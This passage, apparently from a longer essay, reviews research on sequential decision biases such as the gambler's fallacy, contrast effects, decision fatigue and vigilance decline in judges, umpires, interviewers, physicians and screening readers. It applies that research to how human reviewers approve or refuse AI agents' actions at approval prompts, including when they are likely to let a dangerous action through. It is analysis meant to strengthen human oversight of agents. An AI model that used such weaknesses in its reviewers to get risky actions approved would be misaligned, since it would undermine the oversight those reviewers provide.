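Suppose the imaginary urn holds ten cases, five of them good. Before the first case, the reviewer puts the chance of a good one at 5/10, or 50%. After approving the first case, the reviewer believes that four of the remaining nine are good, so the chance falls to 4/9, or 44%. If the reviewer refuses the first case instead, the chance rises to 5/9, or 56%. After two approvals it would be 3/8, or 38%, so the model predicts a stronger reaction to streaks.

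The reviewer then reads the case file and uses Bayes' rule to combine what it shows with the expectation. Suppose the reviewer's readings are right 80% of the time, this one favors approval, and the reviewer approves only when at least 78% sure.

| | Expectation before reading | Confidence after a favorable reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the last case | 50% | 80% | Approve |
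| Last case approved | 44% | 76% | Refuse |
| Last case refused | 56% | 83% | Approve |

The reviewer gives the same file a different answer because of the file before it. If the reviewer's reading were right 95% of the time, they would be 94% sure that the file should be approved, even just after approving another, and would approve it. So the model predicts that alternation is strongest when the evidence is weakest, as it was for umpires judging pitches near the edge of the strike zone. The model also suggests another explanation for the results on experience, which is that veteran judges may commit the fallacy as much as newcomers do, but read cases more accurately and so rely less on their expectations.

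Chen and colleagues can't rule out a contrast effect, in which a good case makes the next look worse by comparison. This would produce almost the same pattern of decisions.

A more direct objection is that people's expectations may not shift at all. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, asked 750 online workers about random sequences. The workers tended to predict a change when asked for the next outcome, but the study found no such tendency when they gave its probability. The researchers concluded that the fallacy arises when people choose an answer, not when they judge how likely each outcome is. If so, the urn model would be wrong about the mechanism, even if decisions do alternate.

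That conclusion has not held up well. In *Replication Report*, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main results from the same data, but also found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probability judgments, with a larger effect after longer streaks. A separate reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, also found the fallacy in those judgments, and found that a model related to Rabin's fits both kinds of answer reasonably well. Still, people seem to react more strongly when they must choose an outcome than when they give a probability, and a reviewer at an approval prompt has to choose.

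*Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (Dorst, 2024) argues that expecting alternation can come from reasonable uncertainty about what produces a sequence. Someone unsure whether a process tends to repeat or switch will, on seeing random data, rule out the repeating versions sooner than the switching ones. A new user of an agent is in a similar position, because they don't know whether its good and bad requests tend to cluster or alternate. But if the requests are independent, letting the last approval sway the next decision is still a bias.

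### Quotas, learning and fairness

Reviewers might also alternate because they are rationing approvals. None of the three groups had an official quota, but a judge could have a private one. In that case only the number of recent grants should matter, not their order. Judges were 3.7 points less likely to grant asylum after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, but only 0.8 points less likely after a grant and then a denial. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05). Umpires showed the same pattern far more clearly, with falls of 1.0 and 0.3 points.

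Loan officers did not react most strongly to their most recent decision. Their approval rate fell more when the earlier approval was two files back (6.9 points) than when it was on the file just before (3.2 points). Chen and colleagues suggest the small sample as a reason, and the two figures are close among moderate officers. Some officers may also have aimed for four approvals in every six files, because the experimenters had told them that about two-thirds of the loans in the pool were good. That would be a private quota, but it would come from a mistake closely related to the gambler's fallacy, which is expecting six files drawn at random to match the pool.

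Another possible explanation is that reviewers learn from each case. A reviewer who isn't sure how strict to be might approve a case, decide that their standard was too low, and raise it for the next one. This is implausible for umpires, whose standard is in the rulebook. Most of the judges and loan officers had years of experience, so one more decision should have taught them little about what standard to use.

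A desire to be fair doesn't seem to explain why umpires alternate their calls. If umpires were making up for doubtful strikes by calling the next pitch a ball, they should alternate more after mistakes than after correct calls. Instead, a previous strike call lowered the chance of another by 0.7 percentage points if it had been wrong and by 1.8 points if it had been right. The effect was also larger after obvious calls, when an umpire has nothing to make up for, than after ambiguous ones.

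A judge might also alternate to avoid looking too soft or too harsh to outsiders who distrust streaks. That can't explain why the loan officers alternated, because their banks received only an overall accuracy score and the officers knew their decisions would not affect any applicant. Judges and umpires work in view of others, so a concern for appearances could explain part of the effect for them.

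### How many decisions the effect reverses

The percentage points in b don't directly show how many decisions come out differently. Let a be the share of cases that the reviewer approves, |b| the size of the effect, and c the chance of approval after a refusal. The chance after an approval is then c − |b|. A share a of all cases follow an approval and the rest follow a refusal, so

a = (1 − a)c + a(c − |b|), which gives c = a + a|b|.

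Assume, as Chen and colleagues do, that the reviewer would approve the same share overall without the bias. After a refusal, approval is then too likely by a|b|, and this applies to a share 1 − a of cases. After an approval, it is too unlikely by (1 − a)|b|, and this applies to a share a. Adding the two gives

share of decisions reversed = 2a(1 − a)|b|.

The formula roughly reproduces the published figures. Under flat pay, loan officers approved 81% of files and |b| was 0.081, which gives 2.5%, against 2.6% in the paper. For moderate officers, the paper gives 9%, which fits a |b| of 0.225 if they approved about 72% of files. For asylum judges, the overall grant rate of 29% and a |b| of 0.033 give 1.3%. The paper reports 1.6% in its results section, rounded to 2% in its introduction. The formula would give 1.6% at a grant rate of around 43%, which is plausible because the narrowest sample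 leaves out the judges who deny nearly everyone. For umpires, the formula gives 0.6% of calls on consecutive pitches, or about 5,600 calls over five seasons.

This effect must be small for approval prompts because reviewers refuse so few of them. The chance of approval after a refusal is a + a|b|, where a is the overall approval rate. That chance can't exceed 1, so |b| can't exceed (1 − a)/a. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so the limit is 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. The asylum estimate of 0.033 is just over the limit and would imply a 100.2% chance of approval after a refusal. The estimate for moderate loan officers is seven times the limit.

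The urn model gives the same limit. If 97% of cases are good, an urn with one bad case holds about 33 cases in total. Once the reviewer draws the bad case, every remaining case is good, so the expectation that the next one is good can't rise any further.

Even if a reviewer never refused two prompts in a row, the formula would give a reversal share of only 0.18%. The effect on dangerous requests could still be larger, because they are harder calls than most. One way to estimate it is to treat the bias as a change in the reviewer's threshold for refusing. Near a 43% grant rate, the asylum effect amounts to a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who faced 10 harmful prompts in 1,000, the same shift after a refusal would raise the approval rate from 97.4% to 97.8% and lower the detection rate from 60% to 57%.

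If harmful requests were scattered at random, few would come right after a refusal, so the lower detection rate at that point would let through about one more harmful action in every 120,000 prompts. More would get through if agents tended to follow a refused request with another harmful one, although a sensible reviewer would then be on guard.

Most prompts follow a long run of approvals. The gambler's fallacy should make reviewers more suspicious after such a run, because a bad request would seem overdue. But in Anthropic's experiment, testers refused less often late in a session, so if the fallacy affected them at all, a stronger effect outweighed it.

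## When do earlier cases push a decision the same way instead?

The judges, loan officers and umpires that Chen and colleagues studied may have alternated their decisions because of a contrast effect rather than the gambler's fallacy. The best evidence for contrast effects comes from interviews. But studies of juries and emergency physicians have found the opposite pattern, in which one decision makes the same decision more likely next time.

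### Interviews for grants and jobs

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analyses two German selection processes. In the first, students applying for a government-funded study grant attended weekend workshops, where each evaluator usually interviewed 12 of them. In the second, a consulting company held interview days on which each evaluator typically saw three applicants. The order was close to random in both, so strong candidates were no more likely than weak ones to follow another strong candidate. Neither process had a daily quota.

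| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes after a yes | −5.7 points (about 15%) | −13.1 points (about 40%) |
| Same change at the start of the sequence | about −10 points | about −15 points |
| Same change at the end | about −3 points | about −9 points |

The company's larger figure mostly reflects its shorter sequences, because the effect was strongest in the first few interviews of both processes.

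Radbruch and Schiprowski also needed a measure of quality that didn't come from the evaluator they were studying, so they averaged the candidate's two other ratings, which different evaluators gave independently. When the previous candidate was better on this measure, the current one got a lower rating. At the grant program, this effect was about 25% as large as the effect of an equal drop in the current candidate's own quality. At the company, it was about 45% as large.

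Grant evaluators could revise their ratings after seeing every candidate, and they seem to have done so, since later candidates also slightly influenced the ratings of earlier ones. Even after these revisions, the previous candidate still affected the ratings and the final outcome. Each candidate had two interviews that could follow someone else's, and one extra yes to either of those previous candidates cut the candidate's chance of a grant or job by about 20%.

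### How the last candidate becomes the benchmark

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain the effect through memory. An interview brings to mind earlier ones that resemble it, and the evaluator judges the candidate against a benchmark made from those memories. Let q be how good the candidate seems alone, n the benchmark and σ the weight of the comparison. The evaluator's judgment is then

V = q + σ(q − n).

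The benchmark is an average of earlier candidates that gives the most weight to recent and similar ones. In the full model, σ also grows with the gap between q and n because people notice large differences more.

Suppose a candidate seems worth 8, the pass mark is 8, and σ is 0.25. Two earlier candidates seemed worth 10 and 6, and the more recent of them gets 60% of the weight. If the 10 came last, the benchmark is 8.4 and the judgment is 7.9, so the candidate fails. If the 6 came last, the benchmark is 7.6 and the judgment is 8.1, so the candidate passes.

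Several results fit this account. In the grant interviews, the effect roughly halved when at least an hour separated two interviews, and it was close to zero when they were a night apart. The long gaps usually included lunch or a group discussion, so rest or distraction may also have weakened the effect. Time alone doesn't explain the pattern, because an interview that ended 45 to 90 minutes earlier had more influence if no other interview had taken place since, perhaps because newer memories interfere with older ones.

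Similarity also mattered in relative terms. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured it by counting the characteristics two candidates shared, such as gender and field of study. A yes to the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points if the previous candidate resembled the current one more than the candidate two places earlier did, and by only about 2 points if the previous candidate resembled the current one less.

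Experience from earlier workshops or interview days made no difference, and neither did extra interviewer training. Asylum judges, by contrast, alternated less as they gained experience.

### Contrast or the gambler's fallacy?

The company's evaluators scored cognitive and non-cognitive skills separately. Strong cognitive skills in one candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as strong non-cognitive skills did. The non-cognitive scores showed a similar pattern, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evaluators reacted more selectively than the gambler's fallacy predicts, since it should lower all of the next candidate's scores after a strong one.

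The previous candidate's quality still mattered after Radbruch and Schiprowski controlled for the vote that candidate received. A belief that a no is due after a yes can't explain this, but a belief about degrees of quality could.

They also argue that the fallacy should make a yes weigh more heavily when it follows another yes, and they found no sign of that. This is weaker evidence against the fallacy than it looks, because the simple urn model does not predict such an effect. If the urn holds ten imaginary cases, five of them good, a yes to the second case instead of a no lowers the expected chance that the third is good by 12.5 percentage points, whether the first was a yes or a no.

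It is harder to explain why relative similarity matters using the gambler's fallacy. A believer in the fallacy would need separate expectations for each kind of candidate, and even then it isn't clear why the resemblance of the candidate two places back should matter. Contrast therefore explains these interviews better, but it may not explain the decisions of umpires or judges.

### Attempts to reduce the effect

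From January 2023, the grant program used its pre-interview briefing to warn evaluators about the contrast effect, summarise the findings and suggest ways to counteract it. The evaluators' votes alternated at least as much as before.

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the warning didn't cut the effect by half or more. Their simplest before-and-after comparison supports this, but their comparison with earlier years is too imprecise to exclude a larger reduction. The warning was also only a short briefing, so a stronger intervention might still work.

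They then simulated reordering the candidates with an algorithm that started with a random candidate and repeatedly added the one least similar to the last. This reduced the average effect by about 40%, or by about 20% when the algorithm used only the candidates' gender. The simulation assumes that evaluators would react to the new order as they had to similar and dissimilar pairs in the past, and nobody has tried the reordering in real interviews. A queue of agent actions is also harder to rearrange, because many steps must happen in a fixed order, but a system could mix requests from unrelated projects.

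Each candidate had three assessments, and both organisations would need about ten per candidate to halve the effect on final decisions. Radbruch and Schiprowski also suggest flagging a rating for discussion if the previous candidate was unusually strong or weak and the rating could change the outcome, but they didn't test how well this would work.

### Juries that convicted after convicting

At the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, an eighteenth-century jury heard dozens of trials in a row and gave a verdict in each. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries between 1751 and 1808. Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose trial followed a conviction, compared with 59% of those whose trial followed an acquittal.

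After controlling for features of the case, Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another by 6.7% to 14.1%. If those percentages are relative to the overall conviction rate of 63%, they come to about 4 to 9 percentage points. Microeconomic Insights' *Jury verdicts*, a longer account of the study, explains that the higher estimate doesn't correct for harsh juries, while the lower one overcorrects by comparing each jury with its own average.

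If the court had scheduled cases with strong evidence together, convictions would have clustered even if every jury judged each case on its merits. Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked whether cases came in runs by type of offence, the defendant's gender or eligibility for the death penalty, and found that they did not for the vast majority of juries. The researchers did not measure the strength of the evidence directly, so some clustering of strong cases remains possible.

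They think juries wanted to be consistent. The link between verdicts was strongest for similar cases and came mainly from the trial just before. A shared influence on the jury's mood, such as a hot courtroom, should have linked trials further apart as well. Emotion may still have played some part. After a trial for a capital offence, juries were more likely to convict the next defendant of a lesser charge, whatever the previous verdict.

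### Emergency physicians

In *Path Dependency in Physician Decisions*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that physicians in an emergency department also tended to make similar treatment decisions for one patient and the next. This positive correlation was stronger when the current patient's condition was more uncertain, when the two patients were similar, and when the physician was inexperienced or tired. Jin and colleagues attribute the correlation to anchoring, the pull of an earlier decision on a later one.

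Clustering is again the main worry, because one road accident can bring in several patients who all need a bed. In *Autocorrelation in Sequential Medical Decisions*, an earlier presentation of the work, Jin, Tang and colleagues describe checks that excluded consecutive patients with the same diagnosis and accounted for crowding, free beds and the latest decisions of the doctor's colleagues. They concluded that the correlation was unrelated to the patients' characteristics.

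They also tested other explanations, and the previous decision seems to have mattered more than the previous patient. If physicians believed that serious cases come in streaks, a severe case should have made the next admission more likely, whatever the physician had decided, but it didn't. If treating a very sick patient made physicians more sympathetic, they should also have ordered more scans or painkillers for the next patient, but they didn't.

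The effect could also reverse, with physicians tending to make opposite decisions when two patients were alike except in the severity of their conditions. This suggests that the same people can repeat an earlier decision or move away from it, depending on whether the similarity or the difference between the cases stands out.

A related effect appears in Dan Ly's study of 7,400 emergency physicians and 417,000 patients with shortness of breath, as described by UCLA Health. Physicians were more likely to test for a blood clot in the lung if they had just seen one diagnosed in another patient. A reviewer who has just caught a dangerous deletion might similarly look harder for others.

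### Pairs of legal cases

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,023 people in total, nearly all of them laypeople. The first three varied the order of two similar cases. In the first experiment, a patient wanted to end his life in the hospital and donate his organs, and the cases differed only in his illness. In the second, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a crewmate. They drew lots in one case and attacked the youngest in his sleep in the other.

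| Decision in favor of the patient or the sailors | When the case came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% |
| Patient with depression | 21% | 9% |
| Sailors who drew lots | 63% | 52% |
| Sailors who attacked the youngest | 29% | 18% |

A wish for consistency could explain why people turned against the patient with multiple sclerosis after refusing the one with depression. It can't explain why they judged the attack more harshly after the more acceptable killing. The third experiment repeated that result, with convictions for the attack rising from 71% to 92%. The paper concludes that a wish for consistency could explain only the first experiment's results.

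A simpler explanation for the results in the table could also be that people were harsher on whichever case came second. If so, part of the result is a position effect, unrelated to how the two cases compare. But two of the four differences in the table could plausibly be due to chance, and a design with only two cases can't separate the explanations.

### Which features of the setting matter?

The studies differ in several ways that might determine whether decisions repeat or alternate.

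| Setting | Chance of the same decision again | Who decides | Cases | Standard | Earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | Lower | One person | Claims from many countries | Law, with room for judgment | Known to others |
| Umpires | Lower | One person | Very similar pitches | Exact rule | Public at once |
| Loan officers | Lower | One person | Similar applications | Own estimate of risk | Private |
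| Interviewers | Lower | One person | Preselected candidates | Written criteria, subjective score | Private until the final meeting |
| Old Bailey juries | Higher | Group | Mostly property crimes | Guilt on the evidence | Public at once |
| Emergency physicians | Higher | One person | Many conditions | Medical judgment | Takes effect quickly |

No single feature explains why earlier cases push decisions the same way in some settings and the opposite way in others. Group discussion might push juries toward consistency, but physicians repeat their decisions without it. Juries might be embarrassed to be seen changing course, yet umpires alternate their calls in front of a crowd. A vague standard leaves more room for influence in either direction, and the effect on umpires was largest for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Similarity between cases strengthens both effects, so it doesn't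 determine the direction by itself.

Some of the difference may also come from the data, because any hidden clustering of similar cases would push the measured link toward repetition.

The timing of the decision may matter too. *Does Exposure to Concurrent Cases Affect Judicial Decisions?* (Desrieux, Espinosa and Visser, 2024) studied the Paris Labor Court, where a panel of four judges hears several cases one after another and then decides them all in one meeting. It found no evidence that compensation in the other cases, including the one heard just before, affected compensation in a given case, though it did detect other influences, such as a panel's political make-up. Waiting until the end to decide may therefore help, but not reliably, since the German grant evaluators could also revise their ratings and still showed contrast.

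Approval prompts share features with several of these settings. One person usually decides, the standard is often unwritten, and the agent acts on the answer immediately. The emergency department is the closest match, but it is not similar enough to predict confidently which way earlier cases will push a decision.

### After 40 harmless approvals

Suppose a reviewer has just approved 40 harmless actions in a row. This is an ordinary event. If a reviewer approves 97% of prompts and each decision is independent, about 30% of all stretches of 40 prompts contain no refusal. (For that reason, the audits of long approval streaks that Yu and colleagues recommend for code review would flag far too many people if applied to prompts.)

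The explanations predict different answers to item 41. The table keeps that item the same and compares a long run with a short one, then a preceding refusal with a preceding approval.

| Explanation | After 40 harmless approvals instead of 5 | After refusing a dangerous action instead of approving a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Contrast | Little change | Fewer refusals |
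| Consistency with the last decision | Little change | More refusals |
| Habituation | Fewer refusals | More refusals, if the refusal breaks the routine |
| Learning about the agent | Fewer refusals | More refusals |

The gambler's fallacy makes a bad action seem overdue after a long run, while habituation and learning both make the reviewer readier to approve.

The contrast effect depends on how item 41 compares with the items before it. A dangerous action should look worse after a series of test runs than after another dangerous action. But five harmless actions are enough to set a harmless benchmark, so 35 more should add little. Contrast is therefore more of a concern right after an alarming action, as when the branch deletion follows the reckless deployment.

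Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both predict fewer refusals after a refusal, but their predictions differ after a reviewer approves an action that looked risky. The simple form of the fallacy depends only on the fact that the reviewer approved, so it predicts that the reviewer will be more suspicious of the next action. Contrast predicts that the next action will look safer than it otherwise would.

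Repeating an earlier decision is most worrying when a dangerous action resembles a harmless one. Suppose a reviewer approves item 40, which deletes an old branch on the developer's own computer, and item 41 deletes one on the shared server. The reviewer may approve item 41 too if they mainly notice that both are deletions, especially if they are tired or unsure what the command does. But if they notice the word "shared", the contrast with the harmless first deletion may make the second more alarming. The wording of the prompt could determine which happens.

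No study has separated these explanations in approvals of agent actions. Anthropic did not report what request came just before the dangerous command in its experiment or how the tester had answered that earlier request. Yu and colleagues compared reviewers' early and late decisions but did not test whether one approval made the next more likely.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment where 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions. Its research questions concern how four interfaces affect decisions, not how one decision affects the next. Twelve decisions per person are also too few to show what happens after 40 approvals.

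## Do reviewers decide worse as a session goes on?

By item 41, a reviewer has already made 40 decisions, and that effort may have changed how they decide, regardless of what they decided earlier. Psychologists have proposed two such effects, decision fatigue and the vigilance decrement. Decision fatigue is a drift toward easier or default choices. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) links it to the growing mental burden of earlier decisions. In the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare targets the longer they spend on a monitoring task.

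The two are easy to confuse at an approval prompt, because both should lead to more approvals of dangerous actions. They are easier to tell apart in other settings.

| Setting | Likely default | Decision fatigue predicts | Vigilance decrement predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Approve | More approvals of harmless and dangerous actions | More dangerous actions approved |
| Parole hearing | Refuse | More refusals | Nothing clear, since there is no rare target |
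| Breast screening | No further tests | Fewer women called back, with or without cancer | Fewer cancers found |

Tiredness should therefore make judges stricter and reviewers of agent actions more lenient. The effect on reviewers depends on the design of the approval prompt, because refusing might become the easy option if they had to justify every approval in writing.

### Parole hearings and meal breaks

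The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is the "hungry judge" study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011). It covers 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time at the start of the day and after each meal, but the rate fell almost to zero by the end of each session.

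Refusals took the judges less work than favorable rulings. They averaged 5.2 minutes and 47 words in the written verdict, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favorable rulings. Nearly half of the refusals only postponed the decision. Danziger and colleagues suggest that judges grew tired and fell back on the status quo, which kept the prisoner in prison. But they didn't measure fatigue, and they couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood explained the change in rulings after a break.

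Judges who had granted a larger share of requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one, so a daily quota of favorable rulings doesn't explain the decline.

### Lawyers and timetables

The result means little if weaker cases came later in each session. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard raised this objection in 2011, after informal interviews with people involved in the hearings, including a judge. As Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last, and that boards might try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they didn't report whether the decline had become smaller.

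Glöckner's own objection applies even if cases arrive in random order. Suppose a judge wants to stop after about an hour and can roughly guess whether the next case will be long. With 15 minutes left, the judge can start almost any case. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that deserve a favorable ruling would fit in the time, compared with 46% of the others. Since 36% of all rulings are favorable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would get a favorable ruling. The judge leaves the longer cases until after the break, which raises the favorable rate at the start of the next session.

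Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases decided by a judge who made no errors and never tired. The share of favorable rulings still fell from about 45% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end. The extra time that favorable rulings take could therefore produce most of the pattern by itself. Danziger and colleagues cite that extra time as a sign that refusal is easier.

The simulation doesn't explain everything. Its rate starts at 45% rather than 65%, and it doesn't easily explain the high rate at the start of the day, since judges are unlikely to carry a long case over to the next morning. It also assumes that judges have some idea of what is coming, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges had none. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the rate still fell by roughly 15 percentage points, but only because the simulation left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original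 charts did, and let neighboring rulings resemble each other.

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied the same parole boards again with newly collected data. Two of the four had worked on the original study. In 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, the share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. After controls, each additional case since the last break lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6.

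Meier and colleagues also tested both objections. Prisoners who appeared later did have lawyers less often, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. But after several checks, including separate analyses of prisoners with and without lawyers, the researchers concluded that representation didn't explain the decline. If judges were postponing long cases until after the break, cases at the start of a session should have been longer than those at the end, but they weren't. Leaving out the first three or the last three cases of each session made the estimated decline smaller but didn't eliminate it.

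Accounts differ on how prisoners were ordered in the queue. The 2011 paper describes the order as depending mainly on when each lawyer arrived. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Only random ordering makes early and late cases comparable by design.

A real position effect still seems more likely than not, but the fall from 65% to almost zero is an unreliable estimate of its size. Fatigue is only one possible cause, and Meier and colleagues also mention hunger and mood.

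Their data do contain evidence, rare in this field, on whether the later decisions were worse and not merely different. A prisoner's chance of eventually returning to prison rose by about one percentage point for each place further back in the session. If the order was arbitrary, the extra refusals late in a session did harm by this measure.

### Loan officers and telephone nurses

Refusal may also be the default for people who decide on loans. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 applications at a major bank and found that credit officers approved fewer of them around midday than early or late in the day. They estimate that the bank would have collected $509,023 more in one month if officers had kept to their early-morning approval rate. But if fatigue only accumulated, approvals would be lowest at the end of the day. Either something revived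 the officers in the afternoon, such as lunch, or the applications they handled at midday were different.

Telephone nurses provide a cleaner comparison because they take whichever call comes next. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's medical helpline. The cautious choice was to have the caller see another health professional the same day. The odds of that choice rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2023). At that rate, a nurse who refers half of callers right after a break would refer about 63% ten calls later. The number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

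Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a stricter test on Sweden's equivalent service, where nurses rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. They first used 203,100 judgments from 200 nurses to find comparisons in which little besides tiredness differed. One compared nurses who had worked for hours with nurses who had just arrived, during the overlap between the morning and afternoon shifts, when both groups answered the same stream of calls. The other compared judgments made just before and just after a break by nurses who had been taking calls intensively.

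The researchers then committed to their predictions, and a journal accepted the plan before they ran the main study. They expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to give higher urgency ratings on average. They found neither effect, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect, though that ratio depends partly on how large an effect they expected. A weaker effect, or one limited to particular kinds of work, remains possible.

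Andersson and colleagues also explain why so many earlier studies could have found decision fatigue where there was none. Researchers often decide what counts as the default after seeing the results, so a change in almost any direction can qualify. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes opposite changes as decision fatigue in its table of past studies. Surgeons scheduled fewer operations toward the end of a shift, and rates of some CT scans in an emergency department fell as the shift went on, but the Scottish nurses arranged more care as they went on.

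Current mental strain may matter more than the number of past decisions. Handel (2026) reports that emergency physicians under heavy cognitive load ordered more tests in total but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones. For similar patients, the same physician admitted 28% more when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. A person supervising several agents at once could be under similar load from the first prompt.

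With approval prompts, we can at least predict which way decision fatigue would push reviewers. Andersson and colleagues reason that tiredness makes information harder to gather, so tired people gather less and rely more on what they already believe. A developer who has approved 97 of the last 100 prompts believes the next one is probably fine. If decision fatigue affects this developer at all, it should make them more likely to approve.

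### Watching for rare targets

Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when radar operators started to miss submarines after about 30 minutes of watching and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They got worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts for such work. For similar reasons, rules limit how long airport staff look at baggage X-rays without a break.

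Almost all of the later evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms nobody. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues reviewed the field and found 608 publications on the vigilance decrement but only four studies of people doing their real jobs. One of the four, the wartime radar report, found a decline. A study of 16 air traffic radar operators didn't, and neither did one that compared baggage screeners on 20-minute sessions with others who could work for up to an hour. The fourth, a Norwegian study of breast screening, found a small decline.

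### The English screening trial

Breast screening resembles reviewing agents' actions in that few cases, about 1%, contain what the reader is looking for. In England, two specialist readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers work in batches of a few dozen women.

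*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the order within a batch mattered. If readers miss more cancers as they tire, two readers who go through a batch in the same order will both be most likely to miss cancers in the same women. If one of them starts from the other end, each woman near either end of the batch gets at least one fresh reader.

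The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centers, where 360 readers examined the mammograms of 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned it to the same-order or opposite-order group. Both groups included forward and backward versions, so readers couldn't tell which group a batch was in.

| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
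|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) | 0.01 points (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 points (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 points (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Changing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of one extra cancer found per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. There was also no effect in the first and last five cases of each batch, where it should have been greatest.

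The second reader could look up the first reader's decision at 30 of the centers, which might have hidden a benefit, but the result was the same at the 16 centers where the system concealed that decision. Readers also departed from the assigned procedure for 13% of women in the opposite-order group, mostly by reading cases out of order, so the trial slightly understates any effect of following it fully.

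This comparison alone is weaker evidence about tiredness than it seems. Suppose a reader catches 90% of cancers when fresh and 70% when tired, and that the two readers' misses are independent. If both read the batch in the same order, together they catch 99% of cancers while fresh and 91% while tired, an average of 95%. If they read it in opposite orders, they catch 97% throughout. Even with this steep decline, reading in the same order would miss only two more cancers in every hundred, or about 0.02% of women screened, and the trial couldn't have ruled out a difference that small.

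Better evidence comes from following each reader through a batch. Between the first case and the fortieth, the odds that a reader found a cancer changed by −1%, with a confidence interval from −7% to +5%. A drop from 90% to 70% would be far outside that range. The recall rate did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, but with over a million cases, the fall in recalls is very unlikely to be due to chance.

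So the order affected individual women, even though it didn't change the totals. A given reader was about 40% more likely to recall the woman whose mammograms came first than the woman whose mammograms came fortieth. Unnecessary recalls should cluster at the start of the batch when both readers use the same order, and be spread more evenly when they use opposite orders.

### Two hundred women without a break

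A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and many readers go straight to the next one. In the 2024 reanalysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined such batches and counted how many women each reader had examined since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
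| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

(These recall rates are lower than the trial report's because the reanalysis counts positions differently, drops the first case after each break and adjusts for differences between readers and between women.)

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, with no statistically significant change in the number of cancers they found. In a national program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls a year. The reanalysis could also count missed cancers, because the researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within three years of a clear result.

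The people who keep going for 200 cases may differ from those who stop after 50, just as the testers who reached the late prompts in Anthropic's experiment may have been hastier from the start. In this study, the researchers could check by comparing sessions of the same length, and the recall rate and reading time fell in every group. They also looked at batches in reverse order, in case the women at the end of the list were simply healthier, and found the same decline.

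However, "no significant change" in detection does not rule out a decline. The best estimate is that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five additional women. Over 200 women that compounds to about 8%, with a confidence interval from a fall of roughly 21% to a rise of 3%. If the 8% is real, for every thousand women at the end of a long session, readers miss about 0.7 more cancers than at the start and spare about 13 healthy women further tests, a trade-off many people would accept.

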